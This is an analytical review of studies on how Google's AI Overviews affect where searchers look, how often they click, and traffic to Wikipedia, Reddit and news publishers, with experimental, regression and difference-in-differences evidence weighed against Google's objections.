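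Half of the fall from 0.31 to 0.09 had already happened with the direct answer, years before AI Overviews. The direct answer also took half of all gaze, so a box at the top can hold people's attention without a language model behind it. This is some evidence for position bias over automation bias, at least for where people look.

The columns are not perfectly comparable because the two experiments had different participants, tasks and page designs. The shares also add up to about 1 in Wu's data but only 0.90 in the Melbourne data, apparently because some of the gaze in the Melbourne experiment fell outside the answer and the ten links. Counting only gaze on the answer and the links would raise the AI Overview's share to about 0.65 and the first link's to 0.10, which would slightly strengthen the main pattern.

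A smaller share of gaze doesn't necessarily mean less time. The Melbourne participants looked at the page for 46 seconds in total, so the first link's 0.09 share was about four seconds. The American students in 2004 looked at the first link for less than a second before they clicked. They were choosing somewhere to go, while the Melbourne participants had a full answer to read and no reason to hurry. The comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to conclude from the shares alone that people now read less of each link.

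The researchers also removed the citation links from the AI Overviews because their eye-tracking equipment couldn't handle them. Participants who wanted a source had to use the links below the answer, so the experiment may have overstated attention to those links. It also can't show whether people look at citations. In *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) have since used eye tracking to study how visual cues relate to trust in AI Overviews. Their team includes Lewandowski, who worked on the German replication.

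### Why advertisements at the top do worse

Being at the top of the page doesn't guarantee the most attention. Allawati and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell put advertisements above ten ordinary links. People looked most at the first ordinary link and less at the advertisements. Allawati and colleagues speculate that their own participants read the AI Overview because it interested them, not just because it was at the top.

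The examination model can't account for this because in it, the chance that someone looks at a result depends only on the result's rank. A better model would also include the type of result. People can recognise an advertisement by its label before reading it, and many have learned that advertisements seldom answer their question. An AI Overview usually answers it, or seems to. Participants didn't need to find the AI Overview especially trustworthy to read it first, and slightly more of them chose the links than the Overview as the more trustworthy.

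Interest and position on the page could also reinforce each other. Users who have found good answers at the top will look there first next time, and a run of bad ones might teach them to skip the AI answer box as they skip advertisements. If so, apparent position bias is partly a habit learned from the quality of earlier results, and it would weaken if that quality fell. The students with reversed results behaved a little like this when they began to look further down, but they were slow to stop favoring the top.

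Allawati and colleagues suggest that future work test other positions for the AI answer, which could separate the effect of users' interest in the answer from the effect of its position. Outside the laboratory, Agarwal and Sen found that the loss of visits occurred in searches where the AI Overview was at the very top, which suggests that position has its own effect.

### Cursor movements outside the laboratory

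Eye trackers are impractical for millions of ordinary searches, so marketing analysts track the mouse cursor instead. People often move the cursor near what they are reading, but they may also leave it still while they read or look away. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) describes American data from February and March 2026, collected from users of Surfer SEO, a tool for people who want their pages to rank higher on Google. Eric Van Buskirk, who also worked on the 2025 trade study, analysed samples of about 75,000 and 100,000 sessions from the full set.

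Searchers stayed on the results page longer when it had an AI Overview. Among people looking for information, 45% were still active after 21 seconds, compared with 22% on pages without one. The gap was largest for navigational searches, in which people type the name of a site they want to reach, with 46% still active compared with 12%. Across all types of search, the share still active ranged from 42% to 49% with an AI Overview and from 12% to 32% without one.

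Van Buskirk concludes that AI Overviews hold people on Google and make them compare links more carefully. AI Overviews plausibly do hold people on Google, since they add more to read, but the size of the effect is doubtful because Google tends to show them for questions that take longer anyway. Even among navigational searches, Google may show an AI Overview for unfamiliar or ambiguous names, which take time to sort out, but not for familiar ones, which people may click on immediately. Differences between types of search nearly disappear with AI Overviews, which could mean that AI Overviews make everyone behave alike or that Google picks out similar searches from every type.

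The data are more useful for checking the laboratory results. About half of the people looking for information had left or stopped being active within 18 seconds, even with an AI Overview on the page. The Melbourne participants looked at their pages for an average of 46 seconds, including 27 seconds on the AI Overview. A median and an average aren't directly comparable, but ordinary searchers seem to be in more of a hurry. If they also start with the AI Overview, many may leave after spending much less time on the links than the participants' 15 seconds.

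Scrolling is harder to interpret, because different behaviors can produce much the same cursor movement. With an AI Overview on the page, 59% of searchers scrolled back up at some point, compared with 51% without one. Among those who did, upward movement typically made up 47.5% of scrolling with an AI Overview and 27% without. Van Buskirk takes this as a sign that people are comparing links. They may also have found an extract below that disagreed with the AI Overview and returned to compare the two, which would be checking without a click. Or they may have glanced at the links, lost interest and gone back up to finish reading the answer.

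## Whether AI Overviews cause people to visit fewer sites

In March 2025, members of the Pew Research Center's panel clicked a search result on 8% of the results pages that had an AI Overview and on 15% of those that didn't. This gap is consistent with AI Overviews causing people to visit fewer sites, but the Overviews appear for different kinds of searches, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. To account for this, Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from randomly chosen users in early 2026.

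### What the Pew panel did after a search

The 900 adults in the panel made 68,879 distinct Google searches during the month and loaded results pages 91,121 times. Chapekis and colleagues worked out what each person did after each results page from the next address in that person's browsing record.

| What the panelist did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
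| Clicked a citation link in the AI Overview | 1% | none to click |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Anything else | about 65% | about 69% |

"Anything else" means the panelist loaded another Google page or went to a site that wasn't among the links the researchers recorded. It was the most common outcome on both kinds of page.

According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 53% of searches with ten or more words produced an AI Overview, compared with 8% of searches with one or two words. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for each search's length, whether it began with a question word and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The model also allowed for some panelists clicking more than others.

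An AI Overview was associated with roughly half the odds of a click (the coefficient was −0.68 in log-odds, and the exponential of −0.68 is about 0.51). Odds are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking. A 15% chance of clicking is odds of about 0.18, and halving those odds to 0.09 gives a chance of about 8%.

The ratio of 0.51 varies with the wording of the search, because the model includes interaction terms. The coefficient moves closer to zero by 0.019 for each extra word, by 0.12 if the search has a question word, and by another 0.12 if it has both a noun and a verb. If the model counts words from zero, a ten-word question with a noun and a verb has a coefficient of about −0.24 and an odds ratio of 0.79. Only the term for length is clearly distinguishable from chance, so 0.79 is a rough figure. Still, the association seems weakest for the kind of search that most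 often gets an AI Overview.

### Google's objections

Google complained that Pew used a "skewed queryset" in a statement that appears in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*. Google also said that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in total traffic. It didn't say which searches Pew had too many of, or publish its own click rate.

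Duane Forrester, who used to work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, told the same outlet that the sample was too small, since people make almost 500 billion Google searches a month. This objection is weak because the precision of an estimate depends on how many people and searches are in the sample, and hardly at all on how many are outside it. The −0.68 coefficient is about 13 times its standard error. A panel of this size is less reliable for small groups, and Search Engine Journal notes that Pew's margin of error for adults under 30 was nearly 14 percentage points.

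The outlet's criticism of the timing is more serious. Because the researchers repeated the March searches in April, they may have put some pages in the wrong group. Random mistakes would mix the two groups and make the gap between them look smaller than it was. But if Google had changed its policy for particular subjects, the mistakes could make the gap look either larger or smaller.

The delay may also have hidden many clicks. The researchers counted a click only when the next address matched a link on the April page. Someone who clicked a news story in March that had dropped out of the results by April would count as having left for a different site. This could partly explain why Pew's click rates are so low. Agarwal and Sen, whose software recorded the page each person saw, found at least one click on about half of searches without an AI Overview, compared with 15% of page visits in Pew's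 study. The studies differ in other ways, but Pew's percentages are probably better for comparing pages with and without AI Overviews than for measuring how often people click.

### Why comparing similar searches isn't enough

Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't support a causal claim. A regression can adjust for the length and grammar of a search, but not for what the person wanted. Someone who types the name of her bank wants a website and will click, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may be content with a number in an extract, even on a page with no AI Overview.

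Researchers had the same difficulty with the boxes that Google added to results pages before it introduced AI answers. In *Google the Gatekeeper*, Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied 477,485 results pages that 1,756 people saw between April and December 2020. Google sometimes showed a featured snippet for one search and an ordinary link for another with nearly the same meaning, or even identical words. The researchers used a language model to find such pairs, then adjusted for remaining differences, such as the other items on the page and whether the person had clicked on anything on the previous page.

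Gleason and colleagues found that featured snippets and direct answers reduced clicks and kept people on the results page longer. Before matching, pages with a knowledge panel (a box of facts to the right of the results) had a click rate 12 percentage points lower than pages without one. After matching, they found no significant effect of the panels on clicks, so most or all of that gap may have come from the kinds of searches that produce a panel.

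Gleason and colleagues cite a 2017 controlled experiment that did not need matching. McMahon, Johnson and Hecht removed knowledge panels and direct answers based on Wikipedia from people's search results, and the rate of visits to Wikipedia rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. So years before a language model wrote any of the answers, Google could take a large share of a site's visits by showing that site's facts on the results page.

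### How Agarwal and Sen hid the AI Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used the same approach for AI Overviews in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. They registered their plan in January 2026, before they had any results, and said which groups of searches they would compare. They posted a draft in April and a revision in June with more data checks and new tests.

The researchers had hoped for about 1,500 participants but ended up with 1,065. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people started the screening survey. Of these, 1,574 didn't meet the criteria, 447 didn't finish the survey or install the browser extension, and 581 had too little recent browsing. The researchers excluded another 43 because of problems with their data, including 19 who rated search results for Google.

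The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Each person took part for two weeks and received a bonus if they kept the extension installed.

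Random assignment makes the people in each group alike on average, including in what they want from a search. The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show an AI Overview to someone whose AI Overviews were hidden, so the researchers could compare searches that showed an AI Overview with searches that would have shown one.

The extension could still have biased the comparison by slowing Google down or putting people off. Either effect would have changed behaviour on every search, so searches without an AI Overview served as a placebo test, because the extension did not change those pages. For these searches in the April draft, the control group averaged 0.63 clicks per search and the hidden group averaged 0.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

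Participants might also have behaved differently if they had noticed the change. At the end, more than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed nothing different or weren't sure. Judging by their comments, none of those who weren't sure had guessed what the extension did. The two groups also dropped out at similar rates, so the hidden group didn't lose its more impatient members.

### The fall in clicks

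The June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that an AI Overview reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. People made an average of 0.37 clicks per search when the AI Overview was there and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The April draft gave these averages as 0.38 and 0.61. Clicks on ads didn't change noticeably, but people clicked ads so rarely that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

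Of every 100 searches with an AI Overview, 73 ended without a visit to another site, compared with 54 when the AI Overview was hidden. The AI Overview therefore accounts for 19 of the 73, and the other 54 would probably have ended that way without it. A search without a click doesn't always mean that the person found an answer. Gleason and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which participants abandoned 22% of their searches and were satisfied with 38% of those. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) also warns that a click or an abandoned search may or may not mean that the search succeeded.

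The AI Overview mainly stopped people from leaving Google at all. It doesn't seem to have made those who left open fewer sites. In the revised figures, searches with at least one click averaged about 1.4 clicks, with or without the AI Overview. However, the people who click when an AI Overview appears may differ from those who click without one.

Organic clicks include clicks on citation links, so the 39.8% drop already accounts for any visits the AI Overview sent to publishers. Agarwal and Sen traced 8% of clicks to citation links. If that means 8% of clicks on pages with an AI Overview, it is about three clicks per 100 searches, while total clicks fell by 25 per 100.

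After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. People who began to see AI Overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. This makes it unlikely that the group whose Overviews were hidden at first happened to contain people who click more anyway. However, only about 60% of participants kept the extension after receiving their bonus, and they may have differed from those who removed it.

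The participants were Americans who take paid surveys, and the extension recorded only what they did in Chrome on a computer. The loss of clicks could be greater on phones, where an AI Overview can push the links off the smaller screen, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From affected searches to all searches

A fall of about 40% applies only to searches that produce an AI Overview. The April draft has the figures needed to calculate the effect on all searches.

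| Type of search | Approximate share of searches | Clicks per search, AI Overview shown | Clicks per search, AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google would show an AI Overview | 42% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google would not show one | 58% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 100% | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The bottom row is an average of the two rows above it, weighted by their shares. For the control group this is 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63, or about 0.52. The fall from 0.64 to 0.52 is about 19%.

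Part of that 19% is probably chance, because the hidden group clicked slightly more even on searches where the extension didn't alter the page. If both groups had made 0.63 clicks on those searches, the overall fall would have been about 16%. The result also depends on how often Google shows AI Overviews. If they appeared on 18% of searches, Pew's 2025 figure, and had the same effect per search, the overall fall would be closer to 7%. Agarwal and Sen expect the loss to grow as Google shows AI Overviews on more searches, though the effect per search could change if Google adds them to different kinds of questions.

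The table also shows that, in the control group, searches with an AI Overview got 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one. When the extension hid the AI Overviews, the gap between the same two kinds of search shrank to 0.05. Google was right that Pew compared unlike searches, but differences between the searches explain only a small part of the gap among Agarwal and Sen's participants. This makes it more likely that Pew's gap also reflects a real effect.

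Google's stronger defence is that people search more when they have AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule this out. Over the two weeks, control participants who stayed to the end averaged 98 searches. The group with AI Overviews hidden averaged about five fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more. Google reports a 10% rise in searches for the types of query that show AI Overviews. If those types make up 42% of searches, the rise would be about four extra searches per person, close to the difference in the experiment.

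An increase of that size wouldn't make up for the lost clicks. At the revised rates, 100 searches without AI Overviews produce 62 clicks. If AI Overviews increase the number of searches to 110, those searches produce about 41 clicks.

Counting each person's total clicks accounts for any change in how much they search. In the April draft, control participants made about 51 organic clicks in two weeks and hidden-group participants made about 60, so total clicks were about 15% lower with AI Overviews. This figure is also rough, because it includes chance differences on searches that the extension didn't change. The estimated loss on searches with an AI Overview is more precise, at 7.6 clicks per person with a standard error of 2.

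### Which visits disappear

The conditional view predicts that the effect will vary with the question. In the June revision, the researchers divided searches into informational (to learn something), navigational (to reach a particular site) and transactional (to buy or do something). PPC Land reports that hiding the AI Overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search and had no significant effect on the other two types.

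However, there is little evidence about the other two types. AI Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational searches and 6% of transactional ones. Informational searches were also the most common, so they made up more than nine in ten searches with an AI Overview. Of the 68,089 searches in the revised data, only about 500 were transactional ones where Google would have shown an AI Overview, so the experiment might miss even a quite large effect on shopping searches.

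The April draft also compares types of user. Hiding the AI Overview added about 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37 and 0.18 for younger people. It added 0.28 for people who said they were comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 for the others. The increase was also larger for people who trusted AI-generated information (0.27) than for those who didn't (0.19), but this difference could be due to chance. The AI Overview reduced clicks in all of these groups, which suggests that the drop in site visits isn't limited to a credulous minority.

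The experiment also tests Reid's claim that the lost visits were mostly "bounce" clicks. Search Engine Journal reports that people used the back button to return to Google after about four in ten clicks, and left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page in about 18% of visits, whether or not the AI Overview was there. Time on the site didn't differ significantly either.

With the AI Overview hidden, 100 searches led to 62 clicks, 37 of which would have happened even with it shown. If 18% of those 37 visits and all of the other 25 had been short, about half of the total would have been short. The measured share was about 18%, which rules out the possibility that nearly all the lost visits were short. If 30% of the extra visits had been short, the total share would have been about 23%, and the experiment might not detect a difference that small. The lost visits may therefore have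 been a little less engaged than the rest, but most of them weren't short.

This calculation assumes that an AI Overview doesn't change how people behave on the sites they still visit. But people who have read the answer might open a citation link only for a quick check. Such visits would make the remaining clicks look worse and could hide a real difference in the ones that disappeared. The researchers also couldn't see whether visitors bought anything. In Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast interview, Sen suggests that Google may be measuring something else.

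These figures are also relevant to Reid's claim that the number of quality clicks has risen slightly. If the six in ten clicks after which users didn't return to the results count as quality clicks, the same 100 searches produce roughly 22 of them with an AI Overview and 37 without one. Reid's claim covers all of Google's traffic over a year, so it could still be true if growth in searching or some other change made up the difference.

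### Satisfaction and AI Mode

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both the control group and the hidden group averaged about 4 out of 5 on all three. The two groups' attitudes to AI in general didn't differ noticeably either.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI Overviews are a service that saves people trouble, because people didn't seem to miss them. Agarwal's explanation, in his interview with Seufert, is that people read what is at the top when it answers their question, and are equally happy to visit a site when it isn't there. He also warns that people might not remember a small gain in convenience two weeks later. Someone who saved 20 seconds on each of 40 searches would have saved over 13 minutes, but might still give Google the same score. The survey didn't test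 whether people had found correct answers, so it can't show whether the extra visits left them better informed.

The AI Mode group's results show that the survey could at least detect a large change. PPC Land reports that people in this group rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower than the control group did, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. They also visited fewer sites, at 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for the control group across all searches. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so clicks per question were probably even lower.

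Many people left this group or got around the extension. Some installed other software that added a code to their searches so that Google showed a plain page of links, and the researchers counted them as dropouts from then on. Those who remained probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the average rating would have been even lower if everyone had stayed. The effect on clicks is harder to judge, because people who are content with a conversation may also rarely open links. For these reasons, Agarwal and Sen call the AI Mode results exploratory. They also forced AI Mode on people for every search, including searches for a particular website, whereas most users can choose when to open it.

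### Whether the top position is the cause

The loss of clicks was almost entirely on pages where the AI Overview was above everything else. These are the figures from the April draft:

| Position of the AI Overview | Clicks per search, shown | Clicks per search, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The pattern was the same in the June revision, where more than 87% of AI Overviews were at the top. The researchers had said in advance that they would make this comparison, so they didn't pick it from many for its striking result.

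The experiment doesn't show whether moving the AI Overview down the page would bring the visits back. The researchers randomly chose who would see an AI Overview, but Google decided where to put it. Google seems to put it at the top for a somewhat different set of searches, since those searches got fewer clicks than the others even when the AI Overview was hidden (right-hand column of the table).

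Google might put an AI Overview lower on the page when it expects people to want a website, a video or a shop. Someone looking for running shoes, for example, will probably open a shop's site wherever the AI Overview appears. Google may also move an AI Overview down when it is less sure that the answer is useful. In either case, the lower AI Overviews would have had little effect on clicks even at the top of the page.

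The effect disappears suddenly, which is another reason to doubt that position is the only cause. Nearly half of the lower AI Overviews in the control group seem to have had only one item above them. People do look at the second item on a page, so if only position mattered, these AI Overviews should still have taken some clicks. The lower AI Overviews showed no effect at all, which suggests that they also appeared for different kinds of search, though there were too few of them to be certain.

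Clicks on individual links don't settle the matter either. When the AI Overview was at the top, the first link got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, the second 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. The first link lost the most clicks, but all three lost about half or slightly more. Each link got roughly as many clicks as the link below it got without an AI Overview, as one would expect if the AI Overview had pushed every link down one place. But clicks would also halve if about half of the people who used to click found what they wanted in the answer and the rest chose among the links as before.

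An experiment could separate these explanations by taking only searches where Google puts an AI Overview at the top and randomly showing people one of four versions of the page. The first would be the normal page, the second would have the same AI Overview below the third link, and the third would have no AI Overview. The fourth would have a box of the same height at the top with nothing useful in it. If clicks recovered when the AI Overview moved down, its position would be the main cause of the lost clicks. If clicks stayed low, people would be stopping once they found the answer, wherever it was on the page. The fourth version would show how many clicks the links lose just by being further down.

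Existing experiments haven't tested moving the AI answer to a different place on the page. *The Washington Post* randomly showed some of the 37,561 readers in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) an AI answer above the results when they searched its website, and showed the others ordinary results. The answer's position never changed, and every article belonged to the same publisher. Agarwal and Sen's extension already rearranges Google's page as it loads, so a version that moved the AI Overview seems feasible. In their registered plan, they estimated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks on searches with an AI Overview. In the podcast, Agarwal also mentions showing only a line or two of the answer, or asking users whether they want to see it, but he doubts that Google would make either change without pressure from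 regulators.

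## What publishers' traffic shows

If AI Overviews remove about 40% of clicks on the searches where they appear, websites should be getting fewer visitors from Google, and many publishers say this is happening. Their traffic records cover millions of people over years, far more than the experiment, which covered about a thousand people over a period of weeks. But the records include only the visits that arrived, so publishers have to guess why other people didn't visit.

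### What the records count, and what else moves them

When someone follows a link, the browser usually passes on the address of the page they came from, and the new site logs a referral. Google's Search Console, a free tool for site owners, adds two figures from before the visit. One is impressions, the number of times Google showed a link to the site, and the other is the click-through rate. They fit together simply:

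visits from Google = impressions × click-through rate

Impressions fall when fewer people search for a subject or when Google stops listing a page. The click-through rate falls when a link moves down or something else on the page draws clicks away. An AI Overview should mainly affect the click-through rate, so a fall in that rate while impressions hold steady is better evidence of its effect than a fall in visits. The PPA, a British magazine trade body, reports that a lifestyle magazine's article on getting rid of an insect stayed on the first page of results with fairly steady impressions, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year, or from 510 visits per 10,000 impressions to 60. This example covers only one article and comes from a body that wants the regulator to act.

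Total visits are much harder to interpret, especially for news. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows US visits to top news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the first of those months included a presidential election, when people read far more news than usual.

People now ask chatbots some of the questions they used to ask Google. UCLA Anderson Review names two sites that suffered in 2023, a year before AI Overviews became the default: the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and the homework-help company Chegg. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to the web traffic firm Similarweb. But they may use it less. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026)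 cites a study in which people who took up chatbots made roughly 20% fewer searches, and small websites lost the most visits.

Reading habits have changed too. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that AI is not the root of publishers' trouble, because they were also losing readers who type in their address or search for them by name. Wikipedia's decline also began before AI Overviews. Similarweb estimates, cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, that visits to Wikipedia fell 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025, and AI Overviews were on by default in the United States for only the last ten months of that period.

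Traffic counts can include bots as well as people. In 2025 Wikipedia seemed to be gaining readers in Brazil until the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found that most of the new traffic was automated. An 8% yearly fall in human visits became visible only after the foundation tightened its filters, according to Gulf News' *From clicks to chat*.

Even click-through rates can fall for reasons other than AI Overviews. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates on queries without an AI Overview dropped 41% between September 2024 and September 2025. Google may have put more advertisements or other boxes on those pages. The mix of queries may also have changed, because each time Google extends AI Overviews to another kind of question, those queries leave the group without them.

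### English Wikipedia against German and French

Wikipedia publishes traffic counts for each article and has no advertising income to protect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared its English edition with its German and French editions using difference-in-differences, a method that removes many confounds.

Suppose an English article gets 1,000 visits a month before the launch and 900 after it, while the German article on the same subject goes from 200 to 190. The German article lost 5% without AI Overviews. If the English article had also lost 5%, it would have had 950 visits. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of 50 visits, or 5.3% of 950. This comparison removes the effect of anything that reduces interest in the subject by the same percentage in both languages.

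The researchers did this for about half a million pairs of articles, with monthly counts of visits from outside search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Their model is

expected visits = exp(a + m + β × English × After)

where a is a constant for each article in each language, m is a constant for each month, and "English" and "After" are 1 for English articles from May 2024 on. The percentage effect is 100 × (exp(β) − 1). With German articles as the comparison, β is −0.0561, a fall of 5.45%. The 95% ranges in this table follow from the study's standard errors.

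| Comparison language | Matched articles | Months after the launch | Fall in English search visits | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 499,927 | May–December 2024 | 5.45% | 3.3–7.6% |
| French | 530,873 | May–December 2024 | 4.82% | 2.2–7.3% |
| Japanese | 315,054 | May–July 2024 | 16.53% | 14.7–18.3% |

The loss is about 100 million visits a month, averaged over the German and French comparisons. It could be larger if it includes the other articles people open once they are on Wikipedia, since links between articles account for roughly 40% of the site's traffic.

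The method assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this by pretending that the launch had happened in March 2024, and found no significant fall then. They also calculated that the result would become indistinguishable from zero if the languages had drifted apart for other reasons by 40% of the largest monthly shift seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French. The researchers consider this robust, but a drift after May as large as the largest one before it would be enough to put the result in doubt.

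Season is one possible source of drift. The months before the launch are winter and spring, and most of the months after it are summer and autumn. If American students stop looking things up in June while German students are still at school, the estimated effect of AI Overviews would include some of that seasonal fall. This could also help explain the Japanese figure, which covers only May to July. The researchers put less weight on that figure because of the short period and the different readership. An April 2026 draft of their paper estimated a loss of about 15%, based on all page views and comparisons with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It found larger falls for articles on culture than for those on science and technology. Every comparison shows a loss, but its size depends heavily on the language chosen.

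### From 5% to a loss per search

Wikipedia's 5% loss isn't directly comparable to the experiment's 40% loss per affected search, because the Wikipedia figure also includes readers in countries that didn't have the feature and searches for which Google didn't show it.

A 5.1% overall loss would mean a loss of about 13% among readers in the United States (5.1 ÷ 0.4) if they make up about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers and were the only ones affected. This estimate is probably too high because Google extended AI Overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries by the end of October, so readers elsewhere must account for some of the loss. Americans may also arrive from search engines more or less often than other readers.

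The loss per affected search is then the overall loss divided by the share of readers with access and by the share of their searches that produced an AI Overview. Nobody measured either share for Wikipedia's readers in 2024, so the table uses two values for each. The 60% for access is a guess that allows for countries added later, and the 18% for searches is Pew's figure for March 2025.

| Readers with access | Loss per affected search if 18% of searches had an AI Overview | Loss if a third did |
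|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 39% |
| 60% | 48% | 26% |

A third may be more accurate for the questions that lead people to an encyclopedia, although many people reach Wikipedia by typing just a name, which rarely produces an AI Overview. Either way, the experiment's 40% is well within the table's range. The Wikipedia study is consistent with that figure but can't confirm it.

Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Referral counts are known to miss some visits from Google, because an app or a privacy setting can withhold the previous address and leave the visit's origin unknown. But this could explain away the result only if such withholding had increased more after May 2024 on English Wikipedia than on the German and French editions. The study is also compatible with Reid's statement that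 total clicks were "relatively stable", since a fall of 5% might count as stable.

### Why Reddit may have gained

Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Reddit and found that commenting increased. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary results but keeps them out of AI Overviews, so the researchers used them as the comparison group. They followed 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and treated 15 August 2024, when AI Overviews reached six more countries, as the start of exposure. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

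They attribute the difference from Wikipedia to what each site offers. Someone who asks for the capital of France needs nothing more than the answer, while someone who asks what it's like to live in Paris may read a summary of a Reddit thread and want to read the thread itself. To test this, they had a language model sort communities by whether a visitor could get most of the value from reading the posts alone. The gain was 7.7 comments a day in communities where this was possible and 17.6 in those where the discussion mattered more. The discussion communities' additional gain in comments disappeared once Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025 and people could ask it follow-up questions.

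However, the study counted comments rather than visits. Most people who look something up on Reddit never write anything, so thousands of them could have stopped visiting without changing the result. Reddit's chief executive, who complains that AI summaries reduce people's need to visit websites, could therefore also be right.

The comparison group is another source of doubt. Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult ones, so over a quarter of the measured gain comes from the decline in the adult communities. Comments in the general communities had also begun to rise relative to the adult ones before August. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the American launch in May, but it could be an older trend. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) makes that more plausible. It ran a similar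 comparison, between informational and hobby communities, at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found that types of community were already diverging at rates comparable to every published estimate of an AI effect.

If the gain is real, being cited can bring a site participants when the answer leaves people wanting more. A citation alone isn't enough, since Wikipedia lost visits even though the Pew Research Center found links to it somewhat more often in AI summaries than in ordinary results. Reddit and Wikipedia differ in how often they are cited as well as in their content. In an analysis reported by Search Engine Journal, Reddit had 21.0% of the citations that went to AI Overviews' ten most-cited sources, and Wikipedia had 5.7%. Marketing agencies often advise clients to get cited because cited brands receive more clicks. The research lead at one agency, Seer Interactive, says it can't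 prove that citations cause the extra clicks, since Google may cite brands that people already click on.

### Figures from publishers and the search industry

Nearly everyone who releases these figures has a legal or commercial use for them. In September 2025 the American judge in the Google search monopoly case refused to give publishers a way to keep their pages out of Google's AI products, and said he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher", as Radsch recounts. Publishers have since supplied evidence to regulators and courts, with mixed success. In October 2026 a judge dismissed two suits over lost traffic. *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* (Campbell, 2026) reports that neither made a compelling case that Google was exploiting its search monopoly. Most of the companies that analyse the data sell tools or advice to worried website owners.

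Ahrefs, which sells search-optimization tools, ran one of the better-designed studies. *New Research* compares desktop click-through rates in December 2023 and December 2025 for 150,000 search terms that had AI Overviews and 150,000 informational terms that did not. It estimates a 58% loss in click-through rate for the top result. Because it has a comparison group and data from before AI Overviews launched, the study is close to a difference-in-differences design. But Google chose which terms got an AI Overview, and clicks on those terms might have fallen faster anyway. In the randomized experiment, the first link lost about half of its clicks.

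The most quoted figure comes from DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, which was asking for a crackdown on Google's AI tools. According to Campaign Asia's *‘The weather is changing’*, DMG told Britain's competition regulator that its desktop click-through rate fell by 89% from 25.2% when an AI Overview appeared, which would leave under 3%. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the fall as "as much as 89%", which makes it a worst case rather than an average.

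An earlier analysis of 5,000 search terms is more informative because it holds the ranking fixed. The *Mail* made it with a software company, according to Press Gazette. When the *Mail* was the first ordinary result, its click-through rate was about 13% on desktop and 20% on phones. Search Engine Land's *Shocking 56% CTR drop* reports that the rate was under 5% on desktop and 7% on phones when the page also had an AI Overview. A lower ranking therefore can't explain the difference, but questions that get an AI Overview may attract fewer clicks even without one. The same objection applies to a study by the search firm Authoritas, which found a loss of almost 50% per query for British publishers. The study was part of a legal complaint to the regulator, according to Brooker (2025) in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*.

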